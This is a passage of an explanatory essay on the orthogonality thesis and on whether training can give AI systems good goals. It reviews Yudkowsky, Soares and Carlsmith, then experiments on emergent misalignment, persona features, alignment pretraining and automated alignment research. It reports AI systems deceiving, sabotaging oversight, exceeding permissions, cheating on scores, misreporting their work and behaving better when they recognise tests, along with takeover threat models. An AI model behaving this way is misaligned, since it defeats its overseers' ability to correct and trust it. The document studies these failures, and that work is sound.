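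If uploading were the only route to superintelligence and the first person uploaded were kind, that restriction might work in our favour. But Bostrom warns that copying the person's brain or later enhancing the copy could easily corrupt their values.

Another possible restriction on AI goals would count against human-compatible ones. Arbital reports that Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that only some goals can be stable in powerful AIs, perhaps because trainers can adequately supervise only goals that are direct functions of the system's sense data. Trainers would then face the problem that AIXI has with faked surveys. It could be easy to give an AI the goal of getting evidence that people are doing well, but impossible to give it the goal of people actually doing well.

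### Easy for the agent, hard for the builder

The strong form of the orthogonality thesis claims that an agent with a tractable goal faces no extra difficulty. Arbital defines this difficulty in terms of the thinking the agent has to do to work out which actions would achieve the goal. The agent does this thinking only once it has the goal, so the thesis does not show how hard it is to give an agent good goals, which is the problem of value loading.

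*Orthogonality*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares two people who learn carpentry, one who needs a table and one who enjoys the work. In this comparison, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis amounts to saying that the person who enjoys the work can cut joints at least as well as the other. That doesn't help a parent get a bored teenager to love carpentry.

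According to the same page, the thesis does not show how easy it is to create an AI with one goal or another, and any given method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. The standard way of training a neural network is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method makes complex, weird and unintended preferences especially easy to instil.

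This sounds like the opposite of Bostrom's view that simple goals would be easier, but both views could be right, each about a different method. A short goal is easier to write directly into a program. When people train a network on examples, they never write the goal down, so its simplicity saves them no effort, and the network acquires whatever motivations the training happens to favour. The ranking of goals from easy to hard can therefore change with the method.

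A superintelligence would almost certainly understand human values, since people are part of the world it would have to predict. But as Dung's point about ethics papers implies, understanding those values would not make it care about them. *Orthogonality* likewise describes an AI that could "ace a written exam on ethics" while something else determined what it did. Similarly, a con artist may know exactly what a lonely person hopes to hear and use that knowledge to rob them.

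The builders' problem is therefore to make a superintelligence's concept of kindness control what it does, since it would learn the concept anyway. In an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that it matters when a system acquires a concept. Natural selection could not have given early humans a desire for genetic fitness as such, because nobody had that concept until recently. Language models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from text early in training, before developers shape their behaviour. Carlsmith accepts that a system can know what honesty is without wanting to be honest, but he thinks that learning human concepts so early makes them more likely to structure its motivations.

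### A rare key and a common function

People often reason about difficulty from how rare or common a thing is. Two examples from computer science show why this is unreliable.

Many encryption systems use a key of 256 bits, which is a string of 256 zeros and ones. There are 2^256 such strings, or about 1.16 × 10^77, and only one of them is the key. A thief whose machine tried 10^18 strings every second would need about 4 × 10^51 years to try them all. The key is equally rare for the owner, but she has it at once because her computer chose 256 random bits and stored them.

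A rare thing can be easy to reach even for someone who starts with no idea where it is. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10^67 different orders, and only one of them is fully sorted by a given sequence of suits and ranks. Shuffling has practically no chance of producing that order, but a child can sort the pack in a few minutes because each card's suit and rank determine its place, and every card put in place is progress. A thief trying to guess a 256-bit key gets no such help, because a guess with 255 bits right fails just as completely as one with half of them right.

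Finding a good goal for a superintelligence is like sorting cards if builders can tell when they are getting closer, and like guessing a key if they can't. They can improve a system step by step if slightly kinder versions behave visibly better in tests. But the tests can't guide them if an unkind system trying to pass scores as well as a kind one.

The other example involves Boolean functions, which take a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. A circuit computes such a function with gates, each of which combines two signals into one. In 1949, the mathematician Claude Shannon counted the functions and the circuits and showed that almost all Boolean functions need huge circuits.

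Nearly every yes-or-no function of 20 binary inputs needs a circuit with more than 20,000 gates. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations of inputs, and a function can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^1,048,576 functions. In a circuit with 20,000 gates, each gate performs one of 16 operations on two signals, and each signal comes from one of the 20 inputs or one of the 20,000 gates. That allows at most 16 × 20,020² ≈ 6.4 × 10^9 choices for each gate, which is less than 2^33, so there are fewer than (2^33)^20,000 = 2^660,000 circuits. Even if every circuit computed a different function, they would cover fewer than one function in 2^388,000. The same reasoning shows that with 100 inputs, nearly every function needs more than 10^27 gates.

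In principle, anyone can therefore obtain a hard function with 100 inputs by tossing a coin to decide the answer for each combination of inputs. Yet nobody has proved that any explicit function in NP needs huge circuits. NP is roughly the class of yes-or-no problems, such as whether a large sudoku puzzle can be completed, for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A proof that one of these problems needs circuits whose size grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs would settle the P versus NP question, a famous open problem in mathematics.

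Shannon's argument, like the proof that an aligned superintelligence exists as an enormous lookup table, is nonconstructive. It shows that most functions are hard to compute without identifying a hard function of interest. Similarly, even if most possible superintelligences were benevolent, people might be unable to show that any particular one was.

### Why the thesis is not evidence that alignment is hard

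Some people treat the orthogonality thesis as evidence that a benevolent superintelligence would be hard to build. They reason that only a tiny fraction of the enormous range of possible goals is good for people, so a superintelligence will almost certainly have a bad one. *IABIED Book Review*, an online review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, illustrates this with the chance of assembling a Boeing 747 by shuffling metal parts. It also compares predicting a bad outcome to predicting that your lottery ticket will lose, which you can do confidently without knowing the winning number.

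The comparison with the 747 is a good argument against choosing goals at random. Boeing built more than 1,500 of these aircraft by following a design, not by assembling parts at random. AI developers also influence the result, unlike lottery players, because they choose the training data and decide what to reward. To conclude that alignment is hard because good goals are rare, one must also assume that developers steer training badly. The review adds this premise by attributing to Yudkowsky and Soares the beliefs that human values are a small and fragile target, that current training methods are imprecise, and that alignment has the features of the hardest engineering problems. The thesis provides no evidence for the second and third beliefs, which are about building AI.

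### Agreeing that it is possible, disagreeing about difficulty

Yudkowsky is one of the best-known pessimists about alignment, but he writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that none of his argument is about "anything being impossible in principle". He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that really work, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

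Yudkowsky's example of a simple idea comes from neural networks. Each unit in a network passes its input through an activation function. For the first decades of the field, most networks used sigmoids, S-shaped curves that transmit the training signal badly through many layers. A much simpler function, which outputs the input if it is positive and zero otherwise, works far better, but researchers took decades to discover and widely adopt it. He expects people to attempt alignment with the equivalent of sigmoids.

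He also does not set a high standard for success. He would accept a powerful AI that did one very large and useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he writes. He does not require proof or exact agreement with human values, so the impossibility arguments that depend on perfect safety do not address what he thinks is difficult.

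He thinks most of the difficulty comes from the last two steps, recognising success and achieving it in time. Scientists normally learn from failed attempts, but if the first AI capable of killing everyone is misaligned, nobody will be left to learn from it. He also thinks that people cannot wait, because about two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, having only one dangerous attempt or having a deadline would each be hard enough alone, and people face both.

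Experiments with weaker systems would help, but Yudkowsky expects them to miss much of the problem, because an advanced AI might start to behave well in order to mislead its makers. If we know nothing about when this would begin, we might guess that it falls in the middle of the order in which the problems of superintelligence appear. About half of the other problems would then first appear after the AI had started to hide things. The guess is arbitrary, as he more or less admits, but the argument requires only that some problems first appear after the deception begins.

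### A claim about current techniques

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like our present understanding of AI, everyone will die. The prediction would not apply to a superintelligence built with the textbook from the future, and they accept that engineers could in theory make an AI that values what people value. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page on the book's website, argues that a superintelligence could in principle have any final goal, but that in practice one built by current methods could end up with any of a huge variety of goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape.

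Yudkowsky and Soares think a benevolent superintelligence would be hard to build mainly because developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training rewards outward behaviour, and many different motivations can produce the same behaviour during training. They compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and gave them desires that served this end in their surroundings, such as a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex. People now understand evolution, but they still don't want to pass on as many genes as possible, and they have invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.

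The analogy with evolution shows that a powerful selection process can produce an intelligent creature that doesn't share the goal it was selected for. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens when the selection is deliberate. Developers can test a system, look inside it and train it again, whereas evolution had no way to examine the human taste for sugar and correct it. But developers can correct only the faults they find.

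The book sometimes goes beyond the conditional claim. In a passage quoted in the review, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". If "no matter how" includes methods nobody has invented, the claim conflicts with what Yudkowsky wrote about the textbook. The more charitable reading is that the phrase covers only variations on today's training.

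### How human must a safe AI's motives be?

Carlsmith shares much of their concern. He thinks that AIs built with current methods may well have strange, inhuman motivations, and that relying on such systems would be extremely dangerous. But he rejects the inference from "alien" to "doomed", because he thinks it assumes that an AI's motives have to be exactly right. He was about to take a job at Anthropic when he published the essay, though he was speaking for himself.

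A sovereign AI, Yudkowsky's term for one that people trust to shape the whole future without correction, might need to have exactly the right goal. A powerful system searches for the most extreme way to satisfy its goal, so a small mistake in the goal can lead to a worthless future. Carlsmith grants this for the sake of argument, but he wants people to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, and he thinks such AIs can tolerate more error.

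Carlsmith compares two tasks involving cats. Sorting photographs by whether they show cats requires a concept of a cat that is right in most cases, and image classifiers do this adequately, though they can misclassify odd images that a person would get right. Producing the most cat-like image possible requires a far more accurate concept, because the search will find any place where the concept differs from ours. He thinks that wanting to reject power grabs resembles sorting photographs, while optimising the future resembles producing the perfect cat.

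He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two concepts agree in every training case but differ in some unusual ones. If an honest AI would be safe, the schmonest one is unsafe only if the concepts differ in a dangerous situation it actually encounters and the difference leads it to seize power. Similarly, you might trust two friends not to rob you even though they would disagree about what counts as honest in some far-fetched cases.

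The reply is strongest against the idea that any imperfection is fatal, but it leaves serious problems unsolved, several of which Carlsmith raises himself. An AI with a strong reason to gain power and a rule against lying may look for a way to gain power without lying. If the rule carries too little weight, the AI will break it when enough is at stake, and if it carries too much, the AI will be too cautious to be useful. These problems would exist even if the AI's concepts exactly matched human ones. If the AI were already deceiving its makers, their evidence that its good behaviour would continue would also be less reliable.

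One of the main disputes is over how much power an AI could easily take. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly imagine a system so dominant that it could take over with almost no effort or risk. Even a slight wish for more resources would then be enough to motivate it. Carlsmith considers systems of intermediate ability, for which a takeover would be risky and people could block many of the opportunities. A modest dislike of breaking rules might then outweigh a modest ambition. Motives that are safe in one system could therefore be disastrous in a more capable one.

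They also disagree about how much the dangerous situations will differ from those in training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to constantly face circumstances radically unlike its training, because greater intelligence gives it more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might be able to raise an AI's abilities only while it has no chance to go rogue, then train and test it thoroughly at its new level before using it for anything important. This would reduce the difference, but it would take time, and Yudkowsky thinks competition will leave very little.

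Carlsmith is optimistic about AI that follows instructions safely, but such an AI may not want people's good for its own sake, as a benevolent superintelligence would. He accepts that current techniques are not suited to producing AIs whose long-term goals we would be happy to see pursued to the limit. He also argues that, by the usual reasoning about power, even an AI with perfect long-term values would take over the world, and he doubts that rule by a perfectly benevolent AI is an ideal to aim for. He wants safe, moderately capable AIs to help people do alignment research and find a better method before anyone builds a superintelligence with alien motives. On whether people could make a superintelligence benevolent today, he is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than their disagreement suggests.

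### Expecting good values from current training

The review also describes optimists who expect a superintelligence soon and think that alignment is easy enough not to worry about. They argue largely from existing chatbots. Developers have made language models helpful and fairly honest by having people rate their answers and training the models to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Much of the good behaviour carries over to conversations unlike those in training. If the same approach keeps working as models become more capable, it would produce a superintelligence that behaves roughly like a good chatbot.

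The older forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* takes a position between the optimists and Yudkowsky. It treats alignment as a solvable machine-learning problem that researchers can study experimentally as models improve. Against the optimists, it warns that the work is not on track, because current methods rely on people to judge the AI's output, and people won't be able to do that reliably when the AI is better than they are. Similarly, a patient can tell whether a doctor is polite but may need another doctor to tell whether the treatment is right.

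Even if the approach kept working, a system's good manners would not show that it was benevolent. A system that aimed to benefit people and one that aimed to get high ratings would give many of the same answers. Their answers would differ when a system could get high ratings without benefiting people, which is likely to happen more often as systems become more capable.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the optimists are entitled to some of their comfort. He complains that people worried about alignment often count an AI's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Suppose you think alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that the chance of a serious incident in the next year is 80% if it is hard and 40% if it is easy. If an incident happens, the probability that alignment is hard rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%.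 If none happens, it has to fall to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%.

Yudkowsky could accept the arithmetic but dispute the numbers. If a system clever enough to be dangerous would avoid incidents until it could win, then a year without incidents is almost as likely when alignment is hard as when it is easy, and should hardly change anyone's mind about the difficulty. The optimists need a reason to think that current systems are not hiding anything, and another to think that more capable ones won't start.

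## What trained models show about instilling good goals

No existing model is a superintelligence, and nobody can yet read a model's final goals. But experiments on today's models can test whether training can change how a system tends to behave without changing what it is able to do. Alignment depends on this, because if behavior improved or worsened only as ability did, developers could not control it separately.

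### Narrow training, broad effects

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on code with security holes, and its behavior changed far outside programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and advocated human eradication. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

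In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that the effect also occurs outside code. They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 user requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and to write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each request. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked every copy 44 unrelated questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

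The copies that learned from wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those that learned from correct ones did not. The wrong answers used to train one copy were all bad advice about car maintenance, but when a user asked for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank. The copies started out identical and differed only in the answers they learned from, so the wrong answers must have caused the change.

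Wang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in four subjects, and it became misaligned in many of them. A reward is a single number, so it gives the model very little information about how a villain behaves. The researchers infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

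### Did the models also lose ability?

A model might give harmful advice because training has made it less capable, in which case the experiment would not show that equally capable models can behave differently. Wang and colleagues screened out incoherent answers, but a model can write coherently and still have become worse at mathematics. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. They measured ability directly, testing the model on multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and following instructions before and after each of the 104 runs.

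They measured misconduct with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, and excluded items on the subject of the training data. If a model behaves badly at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its score for that behaviour is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

which is the share of the remaining room for misconduct that training used up. A model that went from 20% to 60%, for example, would score 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The table gives each model's average over the behaviours and datasets.

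| Model | Rise in misconduct (Δ) | Change in ability, in points | Change in share of coherent answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
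| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ability scores changed by at most 1.7 points in six of the eight models. Llama-3.3-70B shows most clearly that misconduct can rise without much loss of ability. Its misconduct rose by nearly a third of the possible increase, while its ability score stayed almost the same. Ministral-3-14B is the least clear case, since it lost the most ability and some of its bad answers may be mistakes rather than misconduct. For twelve of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on good answers to the same prompts, and these models showed almost no rise in misconduct.

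"Equal ability" is still a slight overstatement, because several models wrote many more incoherent answers after fine-tuning. The misconduct scores cover only the coherent answers. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues think this may be because their fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

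Despite these reservations, the experiment is evidence that good conduct does not come automatically with ability. Two copies of a model can do about equally well in an exam and treat people very differently. We would expect this if the orthogonality thesis held for systems of this kind, though the experiment concerns behaviour and a modest range of ability.

The misaligned models behaved badly only some of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models after fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. It judged 27%, 35% and 27% of their answers to questions on other subjects misaligned, based on 1,344 answers from each model. An agent that single-mindedly wanted to harm people would presumably do so more consistently, unless it was waiting for a better opportunity. Fine-tuning seems more likely to have changed the balance of the models'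 tendencies than to have given them a new final goal.

### Characters a model already knows

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million components, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers, then tested what each one did by artificially increasing or reducing its activity.

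Ten components had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it in the misaligned copies improved their conduct. Several other components respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Some of the reasoning models that had learned to give wrong answers wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy persona".

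Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, which requires it to imitate every sort of character who appears there. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, which can include imitating a character who gives it. That character may also endorse crimes such as bank robbery, even though the fine-tuning was only on bad advice.

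Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this account on four open-weight models. By adjusting single components, they raised misalignment rates to as much as 62% in well-behaved models and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text related to these components, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. In 2001, Yudkowsky asked where an AI's selfish goals would come from, and for language models, fiction seems to be part of the answer.

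The explanation also bears on the difference between implementation dependence, which means that training makes a difference to a system's values, and value loadability, which means that developers can choose those values. Betley and his colleagues trained a model to write bad code, and the resulting model recommended violence. Their training clearly made a difference, but nobody would have predicted the result from the training examples.

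### How little it took to restore good conduct

The same generalisation can also promote good conduct. Wang and colleagues took the copy of GPT-4o that they had misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and that was one ambiguous case. (They report 120 examples, though 35 steps of four would be 140.) With correct health advice instead of secure code, the figure after 35 steps was 0.5%. Health advice contains nothing about programming, so the model did not have to learn better behaviour one subject at a time.

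This is encouraging for anyone who worries that human values have too many parts to teach. If a model has already learned from human writing what a decent adviser is like, a few examples may be enough to bring out the rest of that character. Carlsmith's point that language models learn human concepts before developers shape their behaviour suggests the same.

But the experiment shows how little training is needed to restore good conduct that a model has recently lost. OpenAI had already trained the model to behave well, and 6,000 bad examples may have changed it only slightly. Wang and colleagues claim only that light fine-tuning can reverse this particular kind of misalignment. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misconduct declined during the repair, but some were still slightly above their original levels after 180 steps. The copy repaired with health advice also remained more likely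 to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

A low score on a misalignment test also does not rule out a problem inside the model. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic-persona component was already noticeably more active, but the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on the main test, though it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

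Domingues and colleagues found a similar gap with the eight questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment. On average, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to these questions, but their scores for discrimination rose by 0.18. They also cite work by Dubiński and others in which some attempted repairs hid the misalignment instead of removing it, leaving models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved in particular contexts.

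### What a model reads about AI

Developers can also try to shape a model's conduct before it goes wrong. The web contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that turn on their makers, and a model that learns to predict this text may learn to expect such behaviour from an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

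Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a model. They trained one on ordinary text, one on ordinary text with most of the material about AI removed, and two on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as invented news articles, research papers and film plots. AIs facing a high-stakes decision behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned but tempting for an agent that wants power or wants to survive. In one question, a model designing its own successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for another 1,503, to test whether any effect carried over to them.

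| What the model read | Misaligned choices, questions the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing answers at random would pick the misaligned one half the time, so the model that read ordinary text was close to having no preference. The 9% and 6% rates are well below chance. The 6% is better evidence because those questions describe situations the documents did not cover. Adding good examples also had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has read almost nothing about AIs in such situations has little information to draw on, whereas many of the good documents describe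 an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it.

The effect survived further training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, against 9% for the model that had read about good AIs. Adding the documents about good AIs late also worked. Without the instruction, models chose the misaligned answer 13.2% of the time after the further training if the documents had been present throughout basic training, and 15.2% if they appeared only in its last 1%. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing model, using about half a billion tokens of artificial text instead of five billion or more.

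The versions trained with good documents were slightly less capable, averaging between 45% and 47% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the model trained on ordinary text. This is weak evidence of the handicap that Christiano feared for systems with human values. Part of the loss may be chance, because Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat a full run, which took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor. Adding almost any new text to a mixture that other researchers had tuned for these tests might also have lowered the scores.

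Tice and colleagues describe the test as showing how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. Prediction and conduct are closely connected in a language model, since it acts by producing the text it predicts. But the models were too weak to do the things the questions describe, so nobody could check whether they would act on their answers. The good documents also made no clear difference to emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned the models on narrowly harmful data.

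### Machines that repair other machines

If good conduct takes many small repairs, the total effort depends on how much human work each one needs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the work to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open-weight model. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, checked the score and proposed another, repeating this for up to 48 hours.

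The score on each test was the fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that the method closed. If training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 70%, the method had closed a quarter of the gap. The agents worked on three to five tests at once and had to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions, so a method that did not improve the model on one of the tests scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's ability in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

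The best method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always to a conversational audit in which another AI tries to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked with only one test, their improvements did not carry over in this way. As with the health survey, a system that learns to satisfy one measure of good conduct may learn little else.

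A "mitigated" failure can still largely remain. In two comparisons on flattery, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the distance to a perfect score, though these were single runs.

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. But the researchers could not see results and revise their proposals, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest.

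Their most ambitious test targeted an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Anthropic's slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for it. After training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The released version, after full alignment training, scored 72%. Published recipes for open-weight models use hundreds of thousands of examples or more.

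The gap is small given how little data was used, but Sonnet 5 was searching for whatever raised that score, while Anthropic's training had to serve many other purposes. The early version had also already been trained on some alignment data. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which developers use to make models more capable.

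A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case chance gave it a higher score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating, but an agent that put more weight on its score might have cheated more and hidden it better.

Even if the agents were honest, their research could still be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AIs notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned the next model. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this danger by choosing failures with existing tests. They did not study whether a model wants people's good for its own sake, and nobody has a test for that.

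### Better scores, and models that recognise tests

Developers' reports on their newest models cover much more capable systems than most of these experiments, but the developers are judging their own products. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model until then. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal company tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

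If these figures are right, ability and conduct improved together, which counts against Yao's claim that making a system more capable generally makes it less safe. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. It advises readers to consider the results alongside signs that the model can recognise tests. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning, which its monitors read for signs of misconduct, is harder to rely on than Sol's. So far the evidence comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

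A model can do better on tests by recognising them, even if its behaviour in real use doesn't improve. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see misconduct 1% of the time. If the next model misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 99% of tests, they will see misconduct 0.1% of the time and may report a tenfold improvement.

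The thezvi blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests. The blogger concludes that if scores stay level while tests become easier to recognise, developers are losing ground. That would follow if the models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them, but a model can also recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. The scores do not distinguish the two cases.

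Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found large differences in how often leading models cheat to get a good score without completing the task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models differ in ability as well as training, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of training than a comparison of differently trained copies of one model. Still, ability alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-6.2 Astra also shows signs of recognising tests, so its true rate may be higher.

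### Final goals and more capable systems

The persona experiments give another reason why good conduct does not reveal an AI's final goals, because a well-behaved model may only be imitating a character who cares about people. But imitating such a character may not always differ from caring. If a model imitated a kind character in all circumstances, even when kindness was to its disadvantage, kindness would be among its goals by Armstrong's informal test. None of these experiments tests anything close to all circumstances, and the emergent misalignment results show how easily a new kind of training can bring out a different character.

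There is also reason to expect more capable systems to be harder to correct. GPT-4o did nothing to stop OpenAI from making it villainous and then reversing the change, whereas Gandhi would have refused the pill. If a more capable system protected bad goals as Gandhi would protect his good ones, a few hundred good examples might only teach it to hide those goals. Tice and colleagues think this makes early shaping more valuable, because a model that starts its later training with good tendencies would have less to hide and might never acquire a bad goal worth protecting. They haven't tested this, and their models were too small to do so.

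Supervision may fail before any model starts hiding its goals. In all of these experiments, somebody could tell the good answers from the bad ones. Wang and colleagues used subtly wrong answers to misalign GPT-4o, and these caused slightly more misalignment than obvious errors did. They warn that once models surpass people, trainers may reward wrong answers without noticing. Those trainers might accidentally misalign a very capable system in the same way.

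One hope is that each generation of models will help to align the next. Chen and colleagues' test with Sonnet 5 is a step toward this, but the two models involved were almost equally capable. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only during work that lasts for days, where each experiment is slow. Progress on alignment might then fall behind progress on ability, for which feedback is easier to get.

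People who build the models are divided, and some are worried. In September, OpenAI said that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Moon's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (2026). In November, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) relayed an Axios report based on at least 24 sources at OpenAI and Anthropic. One researcher predicted that if developers make models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The prediction is an informed opinion, not a measurement, but the experiments on weaker models give no strong reason to dismiss it.
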